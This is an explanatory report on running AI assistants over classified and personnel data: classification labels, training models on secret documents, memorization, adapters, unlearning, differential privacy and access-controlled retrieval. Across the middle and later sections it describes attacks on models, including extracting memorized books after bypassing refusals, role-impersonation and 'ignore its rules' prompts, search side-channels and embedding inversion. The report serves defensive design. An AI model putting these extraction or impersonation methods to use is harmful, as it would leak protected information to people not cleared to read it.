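The Ministry of Defence has a separate agreement for Red Hat's software, which can run AI on the ministry's own hardware as well as on clouds. SecurityBrief UK reports that the agreement is meant to give teams a common base for AI projects. The software would suit an isolated network, but the agreement alone doesn't show that anyone uses it on one.

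The Financial Times reported in 2021 that GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 had contracted with Amazon Web Services to host top-secret material. Commercial technology can evidently be used at TOP SECRET, but the contract doesn't show which language models the agencies run today.

These sources name suppliers, and sometimes prices and purposes, but no language model that the UK has authorized at SECRET or TOP SECRET. In the US, by contrast, Microsoft announced that Azure OpenAI could handle Secret data under IL6. The UK may have such models too, since a government has good reasons not to publicize the software on its most sensitive networks.

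The choice of supplier may also change. In March 2026 the government told departments to prioritize British suppliers of AI for national security, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. Google's contract came before that directive. The government has also set up a £500 million unit to support British AI companies. One reason to prefer a domestic company is that foreign authorities may have legal access to data held by a foreign cloud provider.

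### Information from allies

The UK dropped its CONFIDENTIAL level in 2014, when it adopted the three tiers. Canada, the United States and NATO still have one, so an ally's Confidential marking has no exact UK equivalent.

Cabinet Office policy requires the UK to protect an ally's information at least as well as equivalent British information if the two sides have a security agreement. Without one, the UK must protect it at least as well as OFFICIAL information, and a higher tier may be appropriate. Separate rules and agreements give the details for each partner. Where these don't settle how to classify an ally's Confidential report, SECRET is the safer tier, because protection must at least meet the ally's standard.

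If the ministry puts a Canadian Confidential report on its SECRET assistant, the assistant should keep the Canadian marking alongside the British handling tier. Otherwise, a summary sent back to Ottawa might arrive marked UK SECRET, and Canadian staff who could read the original might not be allowed to read the summary. Allies may also audit how the UK protects their information, so the ministry should be able to show them where the report's text has gone, including the index and the logs.

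SECRET and TOP SECRET documents can also carry national caveats, such as UK EYES ONLY or UK/US EYES ONLY, which restrict access by nationality. An American officer on exchange in the North group would not be allowed to read a report marked UK EYES ONLY without its creator's agreement, even with the right clearance and need-to-know.

Caveats combine differently from the categories in the lattice model. A reader has to belong to every need-to-know group on a label, but needs only one of the nationalities on a caveat. When the assistant combines two reports, the required groups therefore add up, while the permitted nationalities shrink to those on both lists. If K is the set of groups and N the set of nationalities, the result has the label:

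(max(L₁, L₂), K₁ ∪ K₂, N₁ ∩ N₂).

If an answer draws on one report marked UK/US EYES ONLY and another marked UK EYES ONLY, only British readers may see it. If an American officer asks the question, the assistant has to exclude the UK EYES ONLY report before the model starts writing. Removing the report's title from the finished answer wouldn't be enough, because its contents might already have shaped the text.

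### Where the ministry's files fall

The personnel files would be OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, with the descriptor PERSONAL DATA. Under *Guidance 1.1*, departments can hold large sets of identifiable personal data at OFFICIAL but should consider extra controls for health data and aggregated sets. The size of the collection therefore doesn't raise the tier by itself. Aggregation would make the files SECRET only if a leak of the whole set could do serious damage, for example to military operations.

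The ministry could host the personnel assistant in its own tenancy on a commercial cloud. Because the assistant would be built specifically to process personal data, the ministry would first need a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people in the files. Under rules like Defra's, a clerk couldn't paste one of those files into an everyday chatbot, even a paid one.

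A foreign intelligence service might well want the postings and medical notes of 10,000 defence staff, and the controls for OFFICIAL are not guaranteed to keep it out. The ministry can add controls above the minimum, such as closer monitoring or a self-hosted model. Moving all the files to SECRET would protect them better, but the clerks would then need a Security Check, and clearance is the same obstacle in Canada and the United States.

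The 500 reports need a SECRET network on dedicated infrastructure, with either a self-hosted model or an isolated cloud service approved for SECRET. The ministry could mark North's reports RECIPIENTS ONLY and list the group's members as recipients. Its engineers would then have to turn that list into an access check on every passage in the index, and update it whenever the group's membership changed.

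## What level does a model take when it is trained on classified data?

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the US Defense Department was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The department already uses models on its classified networks, but according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, they read classified documents without learning from them. Training would put some of the content of surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models' weights.

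Classification regimes assume that information is held in separate items that people can mark and delete. A Secret report, for example, has a marking and a list of permitted readers, and a clerk can shred it. When a model is trained on 500 Secret reports, no separate part of its weights corresponds to any one report. Somebody has to decide what marking the weights get as a whole, and what to do if one report has to be deleted.

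### The Pentagon plan

The training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, where the department would combine its data with a copy of a company's model. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. Before using classified material, the department planned to test models with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

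These conditions do less to protect one part of the department from another than to protect the department from the companies and the outside world. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, saw little risk of the information becoming public, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. He was concerned that if the whole department used one model, staff could get information they weren't cleared to see.

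In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), former CIA analyst Brian Raymond says that when every analyst's assistant knows all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." Raymond explained that an Iraq analyst should not be reading covert sources' reports on Chinese military technology, but she could ask such an assistant for the real names of the agency's sources in some part of Asia. Raymond's company sells tools for retrieval, the main alternative to training, so he gains if agencies accept this argument. The argument is still sound if models do repeat what they have learned.

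There is also a case for training. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the problem a catch-22, because an assistant that has learned too little can't do its job. A trained model also needs less text with each question, so each answer costs less.

There seems to be no public report that training on classified data has begun. The department's agreements with eight companies, announced in May, are for deploying models. In July, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos announced a plan for a cloud inside the sealed facilities where agencies keep intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). The features CoreWeave envisions include secure environments for training and fine-tuning models.

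OpenAI's contract is harder to interpret. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that required the "refinement" of special OpenAI models for national security problems. OpenAI and the department call the document a draft and deny agreeing to its wording on how rarely the models should refuse requests. The February update for classified networks has the same heading on refinement, but the government redacted everything under it. Refinement could mean training on classified data, or training on unclassified examples so that a model refuses fewer military requests.

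Few public rules address this question. A House bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2025), had a section on harmonizing policies for training AI on classified data, which suggests that agencies were following different policies. None of the four sections in the AI part of the enacted law has that heading (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). ISOO acknowledged in its March notice that AI often advances faster than agencies can write guidance for it.

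### How much training text a model keeps

For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 that looked memorized. They confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details.

Their 2022 follow-up, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured what makes memorization more likely. It compared models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters (another word for weights), all trained on the same public collection of text. The team gave each model a passage from that collection and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and 50 of them make about 40 words.

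A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. Models also completed more passages when the text was repeated in the training data or the prompt was longer. The largest model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. These percentages are much higher than they would be for the whole collection, because the test deliberately included a lot of repeated text. The team estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the collection.

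Repetition is a particular problem in intelligence reports, which tend to reuse names, places and background paragraphs. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated passages about 1,000 times as often when they appeared ten times in the training data as when they appeared once. The ministry can remove duplicate paragraphs before training, but it can't easily remove a fact that ten analysts have each put in their own words.

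In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues measured how much information language models can store. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, many of them on random sequences. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by storing it. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold

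8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits.

At eight bits per character, a 3,000-character page takes 24,000 bits, so the model could hold about 1.2 million pages. A language model already predicts much of ordinary English, so it may need only about one bit per character to store the rest, in which case it could hold 9.6 million pages. If the ministry's personnel files average 10 pages and its reports 20, its whole collection is 110,000 pages.

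Both figures are upper limits, because the same weights also have to store grammar, general knowledge and whatever the model kept from its original training. The measurement also comes from smaller models than this one. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize less of each example once the training data exceeds their capacity, because they then do better by learning general patterns. This effect offers the ministry little protection, since its collection is small enough to fit within the model's capacity many times over. Even a model that memorizes little of each document on average could still memorize the most sensitive details, since a covert source's name is only a few characters long.

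Memorized passages can be long. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested models whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to have a better than even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens, given the text before them. They later got the model to generate nearly all of the book, starting from its first line. Even the largest models had not memorized most of the books tested, so this book's popularity surely matters, since the internet contains many copies and quotations of it.

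Commercial services add filters and train their models to refuse such requests. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested four of these services in *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered 76.8% of the same book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without trying to bypass the safeguards. When they tried to bypass them, they recovered 95.8% of a book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. These models are now old, but the results still show that refusals are a poor guide to what the weights contain, because Claude refused at first and then produced nearly the whole book.

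The ministry would be fine-tuning a finished model on a small collection, which differs from training on the whole internet. *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, a 2022 paper by Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah and colleagues, found that models leaked most when only the final layer was trained, and less when small adapters were trained. Shenglai Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that models memorized much more when fine-tuned for summarization and dialogue than when fine-tuned to sort text into categories. Answering questions about reports is closer to summarization and dialogue.

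Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a fine-tuned model can disclose a secret by paraphrasing it as well as by copying it verbatim, and a search for exact matches would miss the paraphrase. The percentages above therefore understate what a model might give away.

The Pentagon's trial on unclassified data would be a good opportunity to measure memorization of text. Engineers could plant invented sentences in the training data, some once and some ten times, and then ask people who haven't seen them to extract them from the model. The department would learn little about this from training on satellite images alone.

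### The level of the weights

Training reads every document and can change any weight in response to it. Under the lattice model, the weights therefore take the least upper bound of all the training documents' labels:

label(weights) = label(base model) ⊕ label(d₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(dₙ).

A base model that a commercial developer trained on public text adds nothing to the fine-tuned model's label. Fine-tuning on the ministry's entire collection gives the weights the label (Secret, {Personnel, North, East, West}), and fine-tuning on the reports alone gives (Secret, {North, East, West}).

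A person may use the model only if her label dominates the label of the weights, which is the least upper bound of the training documents' labels. Her label dominates that bound exactly when it dominates every document's label, so she must be allowed to read every training document. If there is even one she may not read, she may not use the model at all.

The strict rule also fits the US order's definition of derivative classification, which includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified. Model weights are an unusual new form, but people can recover training sentences from them. Under the strict rule, if one of 500 training reports must stay classified for 25 years, the weights must stay classified for 25 years too.

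National caveats further restrict who may use a model. In the UK, if a model is trained on 499 reports marked UK/US EYES ONLY and one marked UK EYES ONLY, no American may use it.

Even this label may be too low, because it doesn't account for aggregation. An official would have to judge separately whether a model trained on all 10,000 personnel files should be Secret.

One objection is that the rule classifies too much. Suppose the ministry trains a small adapter on Secret reports only to learn their layout. The adapter might retain little more than headings, and the US order requires an official who classifies information to be able to describe the damage from its disclosure. An official might reasonably want to test the adapter and release it at a lower level if the tests reveal no secrets.

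But such a test can prove only that a particular team failed with particular methods. A reviewer can read every line of a paper report before downgrading it, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. An adversary who obtains the weights can also keep attacking them for years, using methods that didn't exist when the test was done. Until there is a much better test, the strict rule seems right for anything trained on real Secret text.

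The label also determines where the weights may go. In the United States, weights trained on Secret reports belong in an IL6 environment, and the developer can't take them back to improve its commercial product. Those weights would combine the company's model with the government's secrets, so owning the data doesn't settle who controls them. The contract has to specify who may copy the weights and who must destroy them when it ends.

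### Choosing the documents and the users together

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft reached the same rule from the access lists that companies attach to their files. Under their principle, a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are authorized to read every sensitive document in its training set. Companies can apply it to individual documents without first sorting them into levels and compartments.

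The argument uses a graph with a point for each document and each user, and a line connecting a user to a document if the user may read it. A biclique is a set of users and a set of documents in which every user is connected to every document. It follows that if an organization trains a model on the documents in a biclique and gives it only to the users in that biclique, nobody can learn anything from it that they weren't already allowed to read.

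The result holds however the model behaves, even if it has memorized every word and answers any question. Bhatt and colleagues contrast this with filters that search a model's answers for sensitive patterns such as medical details. A filter can't tell whether an answer came from a document the user isn't allowed to read. The guarantee relies on correct access lists, and it doesn't cover aggregation, since a person may be allowed to read every document separately and still learn something more sensitive from the combination.

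Suppose 200 of the ministry's reports belong to North, 180 to East and 120 to West. North has 40 analysts of its own, East has 30 and West has 20. Five commanders belong to both North and East.

| Training reports | Number of reports | Permitted users | Reports × users |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 45 | 9,000 |
| East | 180 | 35 | 6,300 |
| West | 120 | 20 | 2,400 |
| North and East | 380 | 5 | 1,900 |
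| All three | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts the connections in each biclique. Bhatt and colleagues propose that an administrator with no particular users in mind choose the biclique with the most connections, because it balances the number of documents against the number of users. Here that would be the North model, and East and West would get nothing. The measure is reasonable for a company that wants one widely useful model, but the ministry needs to serve everyone.

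Finding the largest biclique is very slow in general, so they also propose a shortcut. The software takes each distinct access list, collects all the documents that everybody on the list may read, and adds any other user who may read them all. For the ministry, this produces the North, East and West models. The software would produce the combined North and East model only if an administrator requested one for the commanders. Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own data.

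The ministry therefore needs four models. With three compartments, there are 2³ − 1 = 7 possible combinations of membership, each of which could need its own model. Adding the personnel files as a fourth category raises the maximum to 15, and ten compartments would allow 1,023. Most combinations would have no members, but each one with members needs its own training run, storage and testing.

The access lists also change after training. A new analyst in North can start using the North model at once. If the ministry later restricts one North report to ten named people, everybody else in North loses access to the model until engineers retrain it without that report.

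### An adapter for each group

With adapters, the three groups can be kept separate without training a full model for each. They can share one unclassified base model, and each group has its own adapter, trained only on its own reports. The North adapter gets the label (Secret, {North}). When an analyst signs in, the server checks her membership and attaches the adapter she may use. This check is ordinary access control and doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

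A common kind of adapter stores, for each large table of weights, two thin tables whose product is the change to the large one. If the large table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin tables with 16 columns or rows contain

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers.

A model with 32 layers and four such tables per layer needs about 16.8 million adapter weights, a tiny fraction of the base model's billions.

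The adapter could still, in principle, hold all 200 of North's reports. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity would be about 60 million bits. The reports contain about 12 million characters, which would take about 12 million bits at one bit per character. This is only a rough indication, because Morris and colleagues measured whole models, not adapters. Even so, the adapter's size is no reason to give it a lower level.

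For the commanders, the ministry can train a fourth adapter on both groups' reports, or it can attach the North and East adapters together. The second option needs only one adapter per compartment, so ten compartments need ten adapters instead of 1,023, one for every combination. The running model then has the label (Secret, {North, East}). It may not answer well, because neither adapter has learned to connect the two groups' reports.

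*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that separate adapters are expensive to train and handle changes in permissions poorly. These drawbacks seem acceptable for three stable groups, but they would be more serious for an agency with hundreds of compartments and people moving between them every week.

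Engineers also have to keep the training runs separate. If they start the North adapter from a model that has already been trained on East's reports, the adapter may reflect those reports, so its label has to include East. Copies saved during training and the prepared training files need the same label as the finished adapter.

### Permission control inside the model

Another approach is to train or run one model for everybody and make it withhold whatever the current user may not see. Zhang and colleagues do this by adjusting the numbers a model computes internally while processing a question. They noticed that these numbers differ systematically with the permissions stated for the user.

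One method runs sample questions for each department through the model and averages the model's internal numbers to create an anchor for that department. When a user asks a new question, software measures how far the model's internal numbers are from the anchor for the user's department. The model answers normally if the distance is small, and the software refuses if it is large. For distances in between, the software shifts the numbers toward that anchor and away from those of other departments.

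Tests of this method used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 11,000 questions about five business departments, such as finance and legal. When the model had no permission rules, attackers who pretended to have another role succeeded with about 90% of their prompts. Writing the rules into the model's instructions reduced the success rate to between 28% and 31%. The new method reduced it to between 8.4% and 10.1%, but answers took 10% to 25% longer.

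That is a large improvement but still far from what a compartment needs. If attempts were independent, somebody who tried ten prompts would have a 58% to 66% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but a determined insider can learn from failures and choose better prompts. The study assumes an attacker who can ask unlimited questions.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, report better figures with a related method. They found that only 13 to 17 directions in the model's internal numbers account for 80% of the effect of permissions in the two models they tested. Their software learns small adjustments along such directions for each permission level. On questions from a simulated hospital system with four roles and four permission levels for each, between 0% and 2.5% of answers leaked restricted information. At the 2.5% rate, staff asking 1,000 questions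 a day would receive 25 answers that leak restricted information.

In that test, the restricted information was in the prompt with the question, so the result concerns a model's ability to withhold something it has just read. It doesn't establish that the method would suppress text the model memorized in training, where the same information may have appeared in hundreds of places and wordings.

Neither method would lower the classification level of the weights, because both leave the base model's weights unchanged and add a control while the model runs. Anyone who copies the weights can run them without that control. Zhang and colleagues themselves say a model's knowledge is so entangled with its general abilities that cleanly separating one group's knowledge is nearly impossible. Such controls could still be useful as an extra precaution when all users are allowed to see the training data,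 for example to stop an assistant from volunteering a colleague's medical notes in answer to a question about leave.

### Removing a report after training

The ministry may need to remove a report from a model because somebody included it by mistake, an ally withdrew permission to use it, or a review raised it to Top Secret. In the last case, the label of the weights also rises to Top Secret, and if they are on a Secret system, the ministry has a spillage. Declassifying a report lowers the label of the weights only if no other training document requires the current label.

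The reliable remedy is to train again without the report. For an adapter, the ministry discards the old one and trains a new one from the clean base model, which is practical with a few hundred reports. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes a way to reduce retraining in larger projects. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions. To delete an item, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it, starting from a copy saved before that item was used. The developer needs careful records of which documents were used to train each model, and also has to delete any saved copies trained on the item.

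Other methods try to make a trained model forget data without retraining it from scratch. A simple one reverses the usual training step, which makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text, and then trains it on other material to repair the damage to its general abilities. These methods take little compute, and the model may appear to have forgotten the data.

A model that seems to have forgotten information may still hold it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested models after this kind of unlearning. Methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness left, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove. When the researchers stored each weight with only four bits, a routine way to make models smaller and cheaper to run, the share they could recover rose to 83%. This is probably because unlearning had changed the weights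 so slightly that rounding undid much of the change.

For the ministry, that would mean compressing the model to fit on fewer chips could restore its ability to reproduce a report it had unlearned. In 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues found a similar weakness in another unlearning method. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities the method was supposed to have removed. Approximate unlearning may reduce accidental disclosure while a replacement model is being trained, but it isn't an adequate substitute for destroying the old weights.

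### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Suppose that D and D′ are two training sets that differ in a single record, and M is a training method that includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε limits how much the record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a very small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If ε is close to zero, training gives almost the same result with or without the record, so nobody can learn much about the record from the model. In practice, engineers limit each record's influence on every training step and add random noise.

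Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that a North report names a certain village. If δ is negligible and ε is 1, seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e, or about 2.7. The outsider's estimate can then rise to at most 2.7%, which is good protection for a fact in one report.

Now suppose that ten reports name the village. Removing the fact from the training data means changing ten records, and the limits multiply:

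e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(10ε).

With ε still at 1, the odds can now rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises the limit on the outsider's estimate from 2.7% to 99.6%. The mathematics no longer rules out the model revealing the village, though it may not do so. Models are much more likely to repeat text that occurs often, so it would be unwise to assume that the village will stay secret.

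The ministry could restore the original protection by setting ε to 0.1 for each report, but this would add noise and make the answers worse. It would also need to know the largest number of reports that share a secret. To protect North's 200 reports as a group at the same strength, ε would have to be 0.005. A model trained under that limit would be almost the same as one trained without North's reports, so North would have no reason to train it. Bhatt and colleagues likewise conclude that protecting large groups of related documents in this way makes models perform too poorly to use.

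Google applied the method at a larger scale in VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. It trained the model from scratch with ε at no more than 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorization when it prompted the model with training text, and rated the model's usefulness as similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. However, it cautioned that the model can generally provide a fact that occurs in many sequences. A 20-page report spans about 13 sequences, so a secret repeated throughout one report gets much weaker protection than an ε of 2 suggests.

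Differential privacy suits the personnel files better. If the ministry treats everything about one person as a single record, it could train a model on general patterns, such as how long postings usually last, while limiting what the model reveals about any individual. But it wouldn't help a clerk who needs to know how many days of leave a named colleague has left, because the added noise is meant to hide that kind of detail.

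Much of what the ministry wants from training doesn't require classified data. Staff can write invented reports with the right headings, abbreviations and tone but no facts from real reports, and engineers can train a single adapter on them for all three groups. If a reviewer confirms that the invented reports are unclassified, the adapter can be unclassified too. The assistant would then have to look up facts in the documents each time someone asks a question.

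## Can retrieval keep classified documents apart from the model?

Retrieval keeps documents out of the model's weights, but every passage the assistant uses still goes into the model's input. A model can quote or paraphrase anything in its input, so an instruction to withhold part of it is weak protection. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026), a paper by two employees of the software company Red Hat, assumes that the model may leak any text it receives. The system therefore has to check access before it adds a passage to the input.

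Classification regimes rely on systems to decide access to each item before releasing it. Retrieval can work this way because each passage remains a separate item with a known source.

### One question, step by step

Suppose an analyst in North asks which units have moved fuel to a certain harbour since June. A well-designed assistant would work like this:

1. The analyst signs in. The server looks up her clearance and groups in the ministry's records and gives her session the label (Secret, {North}). Nothing she types can change that label.
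2. The server converts her question into numbers and finds the five closest passages among those whose labels hers dominates. It doesn't consider passages from East or West.
3. It adds the five passages to the model's input, along with the question and the standing instructions.
4. The model writes an answer, and the server attaches a list of the source reports.
5. The system saves the exchange in her conversation history, writes a log entry and may keep some results in a cache. All of these copies need at least the label (Secret, {North}).

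Step 2 relies on the label each passage received when the software split the reports. A passage may include text from two paragraphs with different markings, so it is safest to give every passage the label of the whole report, although this hides some harmless paragraphs.

The model makes none of these access decisions. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes the same separation, with a program outside the model that permits or denies each request. That program would still enforce the wrong policy if the labels or the records of who has which role were wrong. If the ministry uses a language model to label its reports, that model's mistakes become access errors.

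Arceo and Narsing tested an access filter on 300 documents from three invented departments. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of questions about another department's documents returned at least one forbidden passage. They also tried 90 prompts in which a user impersonated someone else or told the system to ignore its rules, and 62% to 80% of these retrieved forbidden text. With the filter, none of the questions or prompts did. The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a search. The test assumed that documents were labelled correctly and did not cover dishonest staff who run the servers.

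### Filtering before or after the search

Some systems search the whole index and then remove the passages that the user is not allowed to see. If the five passages closest to the analyst's question include three she can't see, only two remain.

| Place | Search of the whole index | Filter after the search | Filter before the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East, report 112 | Removed | North, report 31 |
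| 2 | North, report 31 | North, report 31 | North, report 144 |
| 3 | East, report 87 | Removed | North, report 58 |
| 4 | West, report 9 | Removed | North, report 17 |
| 5 | North, report 144 | North, report 144 | North, report 160 |

The late filter leaves the model with two passages instead of five. If the analyst knows the assistant normally cites five sources, she can infer that three hidden passages matched her question. If the screen keeps the original numbering, she sees sources 2 and 5 and learns that a hidden passage matched better than anything North has. She could ask about other harbours to work out which ones interest the other groups.

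With the early filter, she gets five passages from North. The list would be the same if East and West had no reports.

A late filter can also remove every passage. North has 200 of the 500 reports, so if each of the top five results has a 40% chance of coming from North, the chance that all five are forbidden is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Arceo and Narsing found a much larger loss when they had the software fetch five times as many passages as it needed and then remove the forbidden ones. The software found all the right passages in an index of 100, but only 0.2% of them in an index of 50,000. No forbidden text got out, but with the larger index the assistant would have been useless.

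*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites an experiment in which late filtering exposed forbidden passages in 86.1% of ordinary queries. Arceo and Narsing's late filter leaked nothing. The two figures were probably measured at different points in the process. In both cases, forbidden passages leave the database, and only the late filter keeps them from the model.

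The survey favours checks inside the database. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) tested such checks on 50,000 documents in *Beyond Similarity Search* and eliminated leakage between customers, which according to the survey had been only 0.2%.

Another option is a separate index for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers this strong protection for the most sensitive material, but warns about duplicated documents and a growing number of combinations. In Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions argues for one index with strong filters instead, because separate indexes duplicate data, lose context and complicate operations.

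Wilcom's point applies to an agency with hundreds of overlapping compartments, but the ministry has only three groups, and each report belongs to one of them, so separate indexes would duplicate nothing. For a commander in both North and East, the application could search both indexes and merge the results. A North analyst's session would have no connection to West's index, so a badly written filter could not return a West report to her.

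Early filtering can make large indexes slower or less accurate. These indexes usually save time by following links between similar passages, so a filter may block the path to a good match. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) surveys remedies such as checking permissions along the path or dividing the data by access rights. The ministry has little need for these remedies because, if its reports yield about 10,000 passages, the software can compare the question with every permitted one.

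### What search scores and delays can reveal

A filter applied after the search can leak information even if it never returns a forbidden passage. Büttcher and Clarke showed this for ordinary file search in *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*, long before language models were connected to search engines.

Keyword search engines give more weight to rare words. A common formula for the weight of a word is

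ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)),

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the analyst adds two notes to the collection, which brings it to 502 documents. One note contains a word she has invented, and the other contains a codeword she has overheard. The invented word appears in one document and has a weight of 5.8. If the codeword also appears in one of East's reports, its weight is only 5.3. By comparing the scores of her own two notes, she learns that a report she can't read contains the codeword.

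In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) used leaks of this kind to recover hidden words letter by letter from two popular search engines. In a PostgreSQL database, they measured response times instead, because a search takes slightly longer when it matches hidden records. They searched a range of numbers to see whether it contained a hidden one, then halved the range and searched again. About 30 halvings are enough to find one number among a billion. They recovered 99.99% of a million identity numbers in two and a half hours. When they changed the index and the access rule so that each search stayed within the user's own records, the attack did no better than guessing.

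These attacks need many precise queries, and the scoring attack also needs visible scores and permission to add documents. A chatbot can restrict most of this access. Espiritu and Cash did not test vector indexes, in which a passage's closeness to a question doesn't depend on the other documents. But many retrieval systems combine vector search with keyword search, which would bring back the scoring leak.

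The Apache ManifoldCF project, which makes open-source software for connecting document stores to search engines, acknowledges that the order of results can reveal the existence of restricted documents. It leaves system designers to decide whether this matters. It usually does for a compartment, because the fact that East is writing about a particular harbour may itself be secret.

### Checking everyone who will read the answer

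People other than the user may read the model's answer. Bhatt and colleagues therefore extend their rule for fine-tuned models to retrieval, so that a passage may enter the input only if everyone involved in the interaction is allowed to read its source. If Alice asks for a draft reply to Bob with a copy to Charlie, the software has to check the access of all three. In a shared document, it has to check the access of everyone who can open it.

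In the lattice model, a group of readers has a joint label made up of their lowest level and the categories they share:

(min(L₁, L₂), K₁ ∩ K₂).

A passage may enter the input only if this joint label dominates the passage's label. A North analyst and a commander who belongs to both North and East have the joint label (Secret, {North}), so the assistant can use North's reports in their shared chat. A North analyst and an East analyst have the joint label (Secret, {}), so the assistant can use neither group's reports in their chat. The same limit applies to a summary of a joint North and East meeting if it goes to everyone who attended, even if the commander asked for it. The commander can still ask a question privately and then decide what to tell the meeting.

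When someone lacks access, Bhatt and colleagues would also let Alice review the draft and consent to the disclosure. That may suit a company where the information is hers to share. An analyst usually has no authority to release a Secret report to another group, so the ministry should turn this option off.

Some assistants also remember facts from earlier conversations. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes storing each fact with a list of the people who were present, and using it later only if every current reader is on that list. In an example from *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), the assistant can use a fact from a group chat with Alice and Bob in a private chat with Bob, but not a fact from a private chat with Alice. If the software can't establish who is present, it uses only public facts.

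The ministry's software should also check that people who took part in a chat still have access to its sources, because people change jobs and lose their need-to-know. When someone new joins a shared chat, the software should check their access to every report used in the earlier messages. If they lack access to any of them, the group can start a new chat.

### A proposed architecture based on clearance levels

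*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) proposes a retrieval design based on NATO's classification levels. Each document has exactly one level, and each user has exactly one clearance and one or more roles that give access to certain documents. When a user asks a question, the vector database searches only the documents that the user's clearance and roles both allow. The design works with both commercial and self-hosted models.

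This is early filtering, and it would keep North's reports from East if the ministry made each group a role. But a user normally needs only one of the roles assigned to a document to read it. A joint report labelled (Secret, {North, East}) requires membership of both groups, so if the ministry assigned it to both roles, members of only one group could read it. The ministry would need a separate role for people in both groups, and another for every other combination in use.

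A single clearance per user is also too simple for officers on exchange, who may have different access to national, allied and NATO information. *enclawed* (2026), a later design for single-user assistants, combines levels with compartments and releasability rules, which fits government practice better.

Özgür and Uygun report no experiments, and their design doesn't cover shared answers, logs or other copies. They also suggest training a separate expert model for each role and level, which would mean 20 models for four roles. Those models could memorize their training documents in their weights, a problem that retrieval avoids.

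### Recovering text from a vector index

Short passages of text can be recovered from the numbers in a vector index. This weakens the argument a supplier might make that the index can run on a less protected system because it contains only numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) describes attack software that guesses the text, converts the guess into numbers and uses the difference from the stored numbers to improve the guess. After several rounds, the software had exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages (about 25 words each).

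Recovery rates depend heavily on the text and the indexing software. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the method to one of OpenAI's commercial services. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones, but the prompts were only 60 to 80 characters long. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) replicated the main results of the 2023 experiment but found that text length can sharply reduce recovery.

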